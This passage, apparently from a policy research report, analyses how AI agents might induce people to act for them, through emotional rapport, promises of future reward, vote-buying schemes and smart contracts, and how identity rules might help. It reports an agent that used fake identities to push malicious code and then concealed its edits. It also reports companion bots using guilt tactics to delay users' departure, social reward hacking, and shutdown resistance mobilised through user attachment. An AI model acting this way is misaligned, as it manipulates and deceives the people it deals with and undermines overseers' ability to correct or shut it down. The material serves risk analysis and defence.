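The second case comes from *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project during a cybersecurity test. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The fake identities manufactured popularity by making it look to that maintainer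 as if several people wanted the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

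Shambaugh did not accept the code, and the maintainer in the AISI case recognised the malicious change and refused it. These two refusals are weak evidence that maintainers can generally resist, because someone who gives in to fake accounts may never find out that they were fake, and so never report it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

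Neither agent offered the maintainer anything for saying yes. MJ Rathbun already had a blog and could as easily have used it to publish an admiring profile of any maintainer who accepted its code. People often become more stubborn when attacked in public, but a maintainer has much less reason to resent a compliment.

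## Emotional rapport

An agent can compliment someone in a single message, but rapport takes many conversations to build, and the benefit it creates is the relationship itself. A widower whose companion chatbot asks about his day every evening would miss those conversations. If he thinks the chatbot might end them, or might be disappointed in him, he has a reason to do what it asks.

Payment controls are of little use here, because any payment goes from the widower to the company that runs the app.

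### From conversation to compliance

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use research on human relationships to explain why people come to feel they have a relationship with an AI. Such relationships have continuity, in that each conversation builds on earlier ones, and interdependence, in that what each party does affects the other. They are also hard to replace, because a relationship with a different partner would be a different relationship. A chatbot that starts afresh each time offers little of this, but it offers more if it can remember its user and carry out tasks for them.

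Rapport can begin with ordinary conversation. The widower mentions his late wife's garden, and the next evening the chatbot asks about the roses. He tells it more, all of which he would have to repeat to a new chatbot. He becomes attached, in the sense that he looks forward to the conversations and minds when they end. Then the chatbot asks him for something. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users may feel indebted to a system or want to please it, and they cite research showing that people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to.

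What he tells the chatbot can also make other inducements more effective. If he has mentioned an unpaid tax bill or an unemployed son, the chatbot can use that to choose favours he would value.

The acceptance condition needs one more term to cover this. If W is the value of the continuing relationship to the person, and q is how much more likely they think it is to end if they refuse, they accept when

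m + v + r + g + qW > c + f + H/N

where g is now the discomfort of disappointing the chatbot. Suppose the widower values each evening's conversation at $5 and looks a year ahead, so that W is about $1,800. If he thinks refusing would add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the relationship, qW is $180. That might be enough to get him to write a letter to his councillor. It would not be enough to get the permit official to sign, since her costs come to $3,050. Even if she were certain of losing a companion she valued as much as he does, she would refuse unless g or another benefit made up the difference. At $9 an evening, the certain loss would be worth almost $3,300 to her and she would sign.

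An AI system can create this kind of attachment without planning to. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants and believes. This earns it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being.

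Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep conversations going. Users sometimes stay longer when the chatbot sounds hurt at their goodbyes, so training makes such replies more common. Nobody asked for them, and the chatbot may have no goal beyond the next reply. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people find it easier to recognise and guard against a deliberate threat.

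Attachment that arises this way becomes an inducement when the system, its developer or someone who has taken control of it asks the user for something and lets them believe that the relationship depends on their answer. Until then it is not an inducement, because nobody is offering the relationship in return for anything.

### Four weeks with a warmer model

A second group led by Kirk (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the middle steps of this process in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from a formal, distant one to one that joked, claimed feelings of its own and showed a close interest in the user. They also chose at random whether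 each participant discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

On scales from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood than people with the colder ones, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also scored about 3 points higher on reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the model or acting on its advice. Topic affected reliance more than warmth did. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored about 7 points higher on reliance than the policy group, and by the fourth week the gap was about 10 points. Users were fairly comfortable disclosing personal information even to the coldest versions, and comfort averaged 68 across all groups.

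Memory mattered less than the theory suggests, making little difference to most of the results even though people could easily tell whether their model had it. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warmer version still thought it was more tailored to them. A system may therefore be able to make users feel known with little information about them.

Attachment also lasted longer than enjoyment. People found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. Warmer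 models produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health. This matters for inducements because W depends on what a person would give up to keep the relationship, which can stay high after the conversations have become less enjoyable.

The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and people reacted less well to the warmest one, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment makes people more willing to do the model a favour, because the model never asked for one. The nearest measure was whether people would spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end of the month. Overall, 44% did, but people with the warmer versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with the colder ones.

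### When users try to leave

The best experimental evidence that people will do something extra when a companion prompts them concerns a tiny favour: staying in the conversation a little longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined six popular apps, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to play the user in 200 conversations on each app and say goodbye after four exchanges.

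On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies pleaded, demanded an answer or described holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on users' well-being, used no such tactics in 200 conversations, so developers can evidently avoid them. The audit does not show whether the other companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training. Across three sets of real conversations, only 11% to 23% included a farewell, though the share was higher in longer conversations.

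De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded slightly differently in this experiment.

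| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

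Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye, but the results are weaker evidence about rapport than they first appear. The hint was by far the most effective. It made people curious about what Jessie wanted to say, and they had to keep chatting to find out, so it is closer to an offer of information than to an appeal to friendship. The plea drew most directly on a relationship, yet it kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral reply and made them much more eager to quit. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement, while anger explained some of the additional messages.

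In another experiment, the hint worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. People don't seem to have needed to feel attached to respond. They seem to have answered the hint out of curiosity and the other replies partly out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after one of the tactics, 43% of users replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested only first meetings, and a plea might have a greater effect on someone who had talked to the same companion every night for a year.

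### Use, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer experiment on ordinary chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied how people used it, including whether it had a voice, and looked at loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

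A revised version of the study reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or prone to dependence may have used it more.

An earlier MIT Media Lab summary reported differences between personal and non-personal conversations, but the revised results are a reason not to rely on those differences. The summary also reported that people who became attached more easily in relationships, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to have negative experiences. The Media Lab notes that the study's design does not establish that these factors caused the negative experiences.

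Whether heavy use causes loneliness or loneliness causes heavy use might matter little to an AI that wanted to use rapport as an inducement. If heavy users tend to be lonelier and more dependent, they are also likely to value the relationship most, because they have fewer alternatives. Either way, the AI could identify them from its usage records.

The two month-long experiments produced different but compatible results. Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth directly over a wide range and found modest changes in attachment, but warmth had no significant effect on emotional or social health. Fang and colleagues varied other features and found no significant effects. Together, the experiments suggest that a few weeks of assigned conversation changes the average person only slightly. Effects could still be stronger in the minority who seek out such conversations themselves.

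### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some members of that minority protested in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. They posted on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example by calling it a friend or mourning it. About 13% expressed dependence on it for work, for example by describing it as a creative partner whose removal had damaged a business. About 6% expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither.

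These two motives correspond to two kinds of inducement. Users who had built their work around GPT-4o resemble the plumber who can no longer do without an agent's bookkeeping. The attached users resemble the widower, and some considered their companion irreplaceable. One wrote that without GPT-4o, a companion named Rui would no longer be himself, which suggests that the same conversations on a newer model would not have satisfied that user.

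Nobody needed to pay these people to defend the model, and nothing in Lai's analysis suggests that GPT-4o asked them to. They were trying to keep a benefit they already had. An AI that many people value could therefore gain defenders against being switched off without asking for them. In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without resistance. They argue that strong emotions in users can prevent a shutdown even if the system never objects to one.

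The campaign is weaker evidence of how common such loyalty is. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and people who used the hashtag wanted the model back. Lai warns that people write public posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. Some of the anger was about having no choice. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice, although the first group had only 31 posts. OpenAI may have reversed its decision partly because it feared losing paying customers, as any company might after withdrawing a popular product.

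These users mostly knew that GPT-4o was an AI. Some laws on companion chatbots require reminding users that they are talking to an AI, but these users would have learned nothing new from such a reminder.

### Personas, missions and harder cases

The #Keep4o posters wanted to keep a product, but the users Adele Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, were doing something closer to an AI's bidding. Their chatbots, many of them GPT-4o, had taken on similar mystical personas. Some of the users posted the personas' manifestos online, called for AI rights, or shared prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots.

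If Lopez is right, these people worked without pay to spread an AI's messages, and at least some did so because they valued their relationship with it. But her account is one person's observation of public posts, and she could not see most of the conversations that led to them. It has no comparison group and no reliable count of the people involved. Some users may have spread the messages because they believed them, enjoyed the attention or were unwell. The similar personas don't establish a shared plan, since copies of one model can produce similar text from similar prompts.

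A more serious allegation comes from a lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had died the previous year. The complaint alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot presented itself as his conscious AI wife and sent him on missions, including one to intercept a truck near Miami International Airport. The complaint says the truck never arrived. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence, but that its models are not perfect.

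If the allegations are true, a bond with a chatbot brought one man close to harming others. But the complaint says he also believed in a conspiracy that did not exist, so the case would involve delusion as well as attachment and would not be purely one of inducement.

### What conversation achieves without a benefit

An AI can also get people to do things through conversation alone, so not everything a user does for an AI companion results from rapport. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

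In one experiment, an AI competed with 56 elite debaters on questions of British policy. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people chatted for about ten minutes with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave an average of about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

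The AI offered the donors nothing and had no relationship with them. Its main advantage in the policy debates seems to have been how much information it could provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims shifted views more, whether or not the claims were accurate.

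Even this experiment did not completely separate information from rapport. Under the restriction, people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, but their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation also fell by 6 or 7 points. In the fundraising experiment, people rated the AI above the professionals for both empathy and argument. Discussing a related set of ratings, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

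The same difficulty arises when a user does a chatbot a favour. He may want to keep the relationship, or the chatbot may have convinced him that the favour is a good idea. In principle, researchers could separate these explanations by assuring a random half of users that the chatbot would treat them the same whatever they decided. For those users q would be close to zero, so if they agreed less often than the others, the difference would show how much the fear of losing the relationship mattered. None of the experiments above did this.

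Rapport might also make persuasion last. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they detected no effect on new donations. An AI that persuades someone in a single conversation therefore has to use that influence quickly, but a companion that talks to the same person every evening can repeat the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effects of repeated conversations still need testing.

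### How far a bond might take people

Most people don't have this kind of bond with an AI. In the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their four-week trial, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. 5% had used an app designed for companionship. Even many regular users probably find the AI helpful without feeling any loyalty to it.

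In a country with 50 million adults, even 4% is 2 million people, and an AI looking for help would need only a few of them. It would also have learned from their conversations which users were most attached to it.

A larger gap in the evidence is what people would do for such a bond. Staying in a chat for another minute takes almost no effort, and posting a complaint on X takes little more. Protesting to keep a product also serves the protester's own interest and rarely harms anyone. By contrast, approving a bad permit or stealing a document means breaking a duty to others and risking a penalty. None of these experiments or surveys shows that bonds with an AI have led people, on any scale, to act against others at risk to themselves. The Gavalas lawsuit concerns only one man, and its allegations are untested.

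Bonds between people do sometimes have this effect, as they did for some of the American spies in Herbig's data. People also lose money through online relationships. Kirk and colleagues cite a City of London Police figure of £94.7 million lost to romance fraud in a year. But the spies' friends and lovers were real people, and victims of romance fraud usually think a real person loves them. People who know their companion is software may feel less obliged to it, as participants did in the games with AI partners.

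An AI would also risk the relationship by asking for too much. The replies in which Jessie pleaded or described grabbing the user made people most inclined to quit, and the warmest model in the four-week trial produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. A user who realises that his companion was friendly to get something may feel much as he would about a human friend who did the same. Small requests that fit naturally into a conversation, such as passing on a message or signing a petition, carry less of this risk than a request to break the law.

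The inducement is also available to only a few systems. An unknown agent seeking a permit would have to persuade the official to talk to it regularly before it had any relationship to offer. The assistant she already confides in would have that relationship from the start, and so would the company that controls it.

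## Promises of future reward

An AI agent with no money, no audience and no relationship with a permit official can still promise her a reward for her signature. If the reward is due years later, the agent need not have anything to give when it makes the promise. Payment controls apply only when the agent tries to pay.

### What a promise is worth

In the acceptance condition, r stands for the expected value of promises. It can be broken down as

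r = p × q × d × R

where p is the chance that the AI will ever be able to deliver, q is the chance that it will keep its word if it can, d is a discount for the delay, and R is the value of the reward to the recipient.

Suppose an agent promises the official $100,000 in five years. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have the money by then and a 25% chance that it would pay her if it did, and she values a dollar in five years at 80 cents today. The promise is worth

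0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 100,000 = $4,000

which is more than the $3,050 she needs.

If she is much more sceptical and puts p at one in a thousand and q at one in a hundred, the same promise is worth 80 cents. But the agent can promise $500 million as easily as $100,000, which brings r back to $4,000 at those odds. A large enough R makes up for any p × q, however small. Philosophers call an argument of this form Pascal's mugging.

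The official has good reasons not to think this way. The odds of payment depend on the size of the promise, because an agent seeking a permit worth $2 million to its user has no obvious reason to pay $500 million for it. If doubling the promised sum halves the chance of payment, r stays the same, and if the chance falls faster than that, a bigger promise is worth less. The last $400 million would also improve her life much less than the first million. She cannot tell whether the odds are one in 100,000 or one in 100 million, yet her decision depends on which is right. Another agent could also promise her $600 million to refuse. If she let such sums decide, she would have to obey whoever promised the most, so she would do better to ignore them all.

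These objections have much less force against a modest promise from someone who might plausibly pay.

### Winning a vote for $3

Some promises can influence people even if they never have to be kept. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that an outsider can sometimes win a majority vote at almost no cost by promising each voter a large reward that is due only in circumstances that will not arise. An earlier version (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and fill it with houses, and needs two of their three votes.

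Suppose each neighbour would lose $10,000 if the sale went through. The developer promises each of them $1 for voting yes, plus another $10,000 if that vote is decisive, meaning that the sale would have failed without it. Each neighbour then faces three possible cases.

| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | Sale fails: $0 | Sale fails, $1 paid: +$1 |
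| One yes, one no | Sale fails: $0 | Sale passes on this vote, $10,001 paid: +$1 |
| Both yes | Sale passes: −$10,000 | Sale passes anyway, $1 paid: −$9,999 |

Each neighbour is $1 better off voting yes whatever the other two do, so all three vote yes. The sale would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the developer owes only $3. The neighbours have lost $30,000 between them, although the developer has kept every promise.

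A single owner with $10,000 to lose would have demanded at least that much, so in this case bribing a committee is cheaper than bribing one person. The developer's gain can also be far smaller than the neighbours' loss, since even a $5,000 profit would justify paying $3 in bribes. The scheme works on committees of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. Each neighbour is like the person Grace describes who expects others to go ahead anyway, except that here the offer itself creates that expectation.

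Dal Bó suggests this could help explain why some interest groups get political favours worth far more than they spend on influence. But there are simpler explanations, such as Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them.

### The same idea in cryptocurrency voting

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a similar scheme in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credits it to Andrew Miller. The scheme targets SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which users vote on whether a statement about the world is true. Users who vote with the majority earn a reward, P, and the others earn nothing. If users expect everyone else to vote truthfully, they have a reason to do the same.

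An attacker promises to pay everyone who votes for the false answer P + ε, slightly more than the reward P, but only if the true answer wins. If P is $10 and the attacker promises $11, a voter earns the following amounts:

| | Vote for the true answer | Vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote for the false answer | $0 | $10 |

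Voting for the false answer pays more in both rows. If everyone votes for it, the false answer wins, the system pays the voters their usual $10, and the attacker owes nothing. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail does better by supporting it, because the attacker has promised to compensate voters if it fails. Unlike Dal Bó's neighbours, these voters don't lose money, but the false answer harms people who rely on it.

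Buterin considers several defences, including requiring large deposits and taking them from the losing side when a vote is close, so the promised bribe would have to exceed the deposit. Voters could also agree to split, with just over half voting for the truth and the rest collecting the bribe, but each truthful voter would then earn more by switching to the false answer.

The same reasoning applies to Bitcoin-style mining, in which miners earn rewards only if they work on the version of the ledger that wins. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman argues that bribing many small miners can cost less than an earlier estimate suggested, because each miner's choice barely affects the outcome. Buterin points out that mining has survived despite this flaw, and suggests there may be enough altruism to leave attackers unsure of success.

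### What breaks these schemes

The voters have to believe the offer. Buterin notes in a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), that the attacker must be willing to commit to a large enough bribe. The first version of the voting article, Dal Bó (2000), examines what happens if voters ignore offers that add up to more than the briber could gain. If the neighbours think the developer will gain more than $20,000, enough to compensate two of them, the developer can still win for almost nothing. If they think the gain is smaller, the scheme may fail. The developer therefore benefits from seeming rich and eager, whereas buyers usually try to hide how much they want something. An AI that people believed to be powerful would have the same advantage.

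The developer also has to see how each neighbour voted. In a secret ballot, the developer can reward people only for the overall result, and a certain win costs just over $20,000. It costs the same if the developer can only offer a simple payment for each yes vote. Under a unanimity rule, it costs about $30,000 because every vote is decisive. But simple payments may be cheaper if everyone knows about them. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that the cheapest strategy in its model is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because they expect the proposal to pass anyway.

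The neighbours can all agree to vote no, but each still gains $1 by breaking the agreement. To protect themselves, they need an agreement with a penalty, such as a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays the others $500. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can do something similar for legislators by making deals among them enforceable. A committee can also protect itself by voting secretly, before it considers the proposal, on whether to require unanimity.

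Voters who dislike being bought, or who could be punished for it, cost more. Suppose that voting yes costs each person c + f in discomfort and expected penalties whatever the result, and that each loses L if the proposal passes. The briber must then spend roughly the smaller of

2 × (L + c + f) and 3 × (c + f)

The developer can buy two votes outright for 2 × (L + c + f). Alternatively, it can spend 3 × (c + f) to compensate all three voters for their discomfort and promise to pay L for a decisive vote, which it never has to pay. If each neighbour's discomfort amounts to $200, the second approach costs about $600 instead of $20,400.

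The result is very different if three officials vote on the building permit. For each of them, L is the $50 share of the city's loss and c + f is $3,000. Buying two votes outright costs about $6,100, while the scheme with contingent promises costs $9,000, so the agent gains nothing from using it. The scheme saves only the cost of compensating voters for the outcome, which is very small for these officials. The scheme is most dangerous to groups whose members could lose a lot from the result but feel free to vote either way, such as shareholders deciding on a takeover.

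### Would an AI keep its word?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that people should not let an AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a promised share of the future. In their view, people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because humans evolved a general distaste for cheating, which was easier to evolve than a precise sense of when reputation matters. They think training is unlikely to give an AI the same instinct. They also argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody could punish it for cheating.

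Even a sincere AI could not solve this problem alone, because people can't tell it from one that is lying or mistaken about how it will later behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The buyer should pay only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working, and a dishonest salesman who can recognise an ignorant buyer will offer the broken cars. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has proved that simple programs can cooperate reliably if they can read each other's code, but people can't read an AI's mind that way.

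This argument concerns an AI that no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but they doubt that a weak AI's promise would bind the more capable one it becomes, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. The argument therefore applies most directly to rewards that depend on an AI gaining power, such as the better treatment offered to the human allies Karnofsky describes.

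However, an AI's false promise influences the official as much as a sincere one if she believes it. She decides whether to sign before the reward is due, so r depends on what she believes at that moment. Some X users acted on just a hint from Truth Terminal about a future token.

But most sensible people discount an unbacked offer from a stranger, and they would discount an AI's offers further if they accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The official should be especially wary, because she can't ask a court to make an agent pay a bribe. Unbacked promises are therefore likely to work mostly on unusually trusting people, or for very small requests. If someone values the effort of forwarding a document at $2, a promise of $1,000 is worth accepting even with a one-in-400 chance of being paid.

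Proposals for people to make deals with AI systems have the same problem in reverse, because the AI has to trust the people. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in mid-2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and that some of these users never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it wrong to make such a promise without intending to keep it.

### What could back a promise

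An agent could build a record of keeping small promises, for example by promising people $20 and always paying. Dal Bó assumes that voters believe the briber, and suggests that this assumption is natural when the briber is a large company that deals with many committees over the years and wants a reputation for paying.

An AI agent's record of small payments is weak evidence that it will make a large one. An agent that cares only about its reputation will keep a promise if paying costs less than the reputation is worth. If its reputation is worth $5,000 in future dealings, it would pay a promised $500 but default on a promised $50,000. An agent can also escape a bad record by opening a new account, unless people refuse to deal with accounts that have no history.

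Schemes like the developer's make it even cheaper to build a record of keeping promises. The developer could have owed as much as $20,002, if exactly two neighbours had voted yes and both votes had been decisive. The developer actually paid $3 and broke no promise, so other committees may hear only that this developer always pays.

A human intermediary could make an agent's promise more believable. Suppose a lawyer holds $5,000 for the official and agrees to release it once she issues the permit. She then has to trust the lawyer instead of the agent. But the lawyer knows enough to report them both, and somebody has to provide the $5,000 in advance. If the intermediary promised to pay with his own money, no deposit would be needed, but the agent would first have to persuade him to take that risk.

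A smart contract can replace the intermediary. It is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically when stated conditions are met. Usually nobody, including its creator, can change the program once it is running. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, warn that this could help AI agents find collaborators for harmful projects. People who break the law together often distrust each other and can't rely on the courts, but a smart contract can guarantee payment for work that meets its conditions. The contract might attract collaborators long after someone had shut the agent down, and those collaborators might not know that an AI was involved.

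If the contract already holds the money and can verify that the recipient has done her part, p and q are both close to 1. But it can't pay out money nobody has put in, so it can't back a promise of wealth the AI hopes to acquire later. Verification is fairly simple for a vote recorded on the same blockchain, but harder for a building permit, because the contract needs outside data to confirm that the official has signed. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that authorities can intervene where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, that issuers can freeze some stablecoins, and that some contracts include a way to stop the contract from running.

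Payment controls could limit promises backed in this way if they cover the money an agent locks up as well as the money it ends up spending. To back the offer to the three neighbours in full, an agent would have to lock up $20,002, although it would spend only $3. In the SchellingCoin example with 1,001 voters, the attacker would have to lock up $5,500, enough to pay $11 to each of 500 people on the losing side, and would then get it all back. A $500 cap would prevent both schemes if it applied to every transfer from the agent's wallet, but neither if it applied only to final payments.

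### When keeping a promise would pay

Two formal models examine when a powerful AI that doesn't care about people would have a reason to treat them well. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that wants the zinc people produce and can either buy it or steal it. The AI buys the zinc if people can punish theft and would find it worthwhile. Otherwise, it may still limit what it takes if people can move to a rival AI's territory, or if it is patient enough to care about what they will produce later.

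A patient AI with no rivals takes a moderate amount in each period, instead of taking everything at once, if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything now, s is the smaller amount it can take in each later period, T is the moderate amount, and δ is the value it places on income one period later, relative to income now. If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, the AI restrains itself when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects δ to be high, because an AI that can be backed up has no natural lifespan. But restraint here means a steady tax, and people still get nothing in return for their zinc.

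Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that deals with people only once. It would take any zinc they have already produced, so they produce only enough for themselves. If the AI wants more and is patient enough to wait, it has to compensate them in advance, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, is less optimistic. In this model, an AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

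x < D + γ

where x is the share of all resources that they need to be as well off as before, D is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human help, and γ is the fraction that people could cost it in a conflict. Suppose x is 20%. If D is 15% and γ is 10%, such a deal may be possible. If D falls to 5% and γ to 2% as the AI becomes more capable, it is not.

An AI that expects to grow stronger has trouble making a credible promise to keep today's terms. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people stop the AI's development if they expect worse terms later, even when a reliable promise would have left both sides better off. Mohseni concludes that a way to bind the AI is most likely to work if people create it while they still have leverage.

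The models reach different conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how long an AI will need people. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might leave routine production to humans so it could spend its own computing power on harder problems. Mohseni accepts that human work might still add something, but argues that it has to be worth more than the resources people need. Both models are theoretical and mostly treat humanity as one party. A single collaborator is in a weaker position because the AI may be able to find someone else. Mohseni shows that when identical groups can all supply what the AI needs, competition leaves each with no more than it would get without a deal.

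For rewards that an AI promises to deliver once it is in charge, p and q therefore tend to move in opposite directions. The more powerful the AI becomes, the better able it is to deliver them, but the less it needs the people who helped it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Mir Jafar, an eighteenth-century commander whom the East India Company offered to help become ruler of Bengal. Soon afterwards, the Company effectively ruled Bengal itself. They also acknowledge that many rulers have rewarded their foreign supporters generously.

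A promise is more believable if the AI will need the same person again. Someone who runs a server for the AI every month can stop if it does not deliver the reward. The permit official signs only once, and the AI may not need her after the permit is final. If she realises this, she will ask for her reward before she signs, and the AI will need money or another benefit that it can provide immediately.

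## What identity rules can reach

An identity rule ties an AI agent, an account or a user to a verified person, company or registration. A permit official deciding whether to believe an agent's promise would want to know who is behind the agent, and so would anyone who later investigates the permit. Banks verify their account holders, but an agent that offers information or free tax preparation may never deal with a bank. The check would have to happen elsewhere, such as when the agent opens an account on a platform or first contacts a stranger.

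### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, so two people using the same model would use two instances. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as past incidents, safety certificates and the name of the deployer (the company that runs the system for its users). The deployer would issue the ID, and a service that the instance tried to use, such as a telephone company, would check it. A digital signature would show that the ID came from the deployer.

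In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents to make them. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, which contains a link to the original agent. When victims complain, the police follow the links, obtain the deployers' logs and find the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. A user could also choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, or break the link between two sessions by copying text by hand between them.

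"IDs for AI Systems" suggests that IDs are most warranted where AI systems can have a large effect on the world, such as when they contact humans. ID checks on crowdwork sites, telephone services and messaging apps would cover the first contact in many cases where an AI system offers someone an inducement. But the paper recommends only limited experimentation with IDs, and it would still let agents without them use services, perhaps with tighter limits on how much they can do.

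This kind of ID need not name the user. Verifying a person or company and linking them to an agent or its actions is an additional step, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without revealing the driver's identity to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to someone with a good reason to ask, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations.

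### Registration and the problem of counting agents

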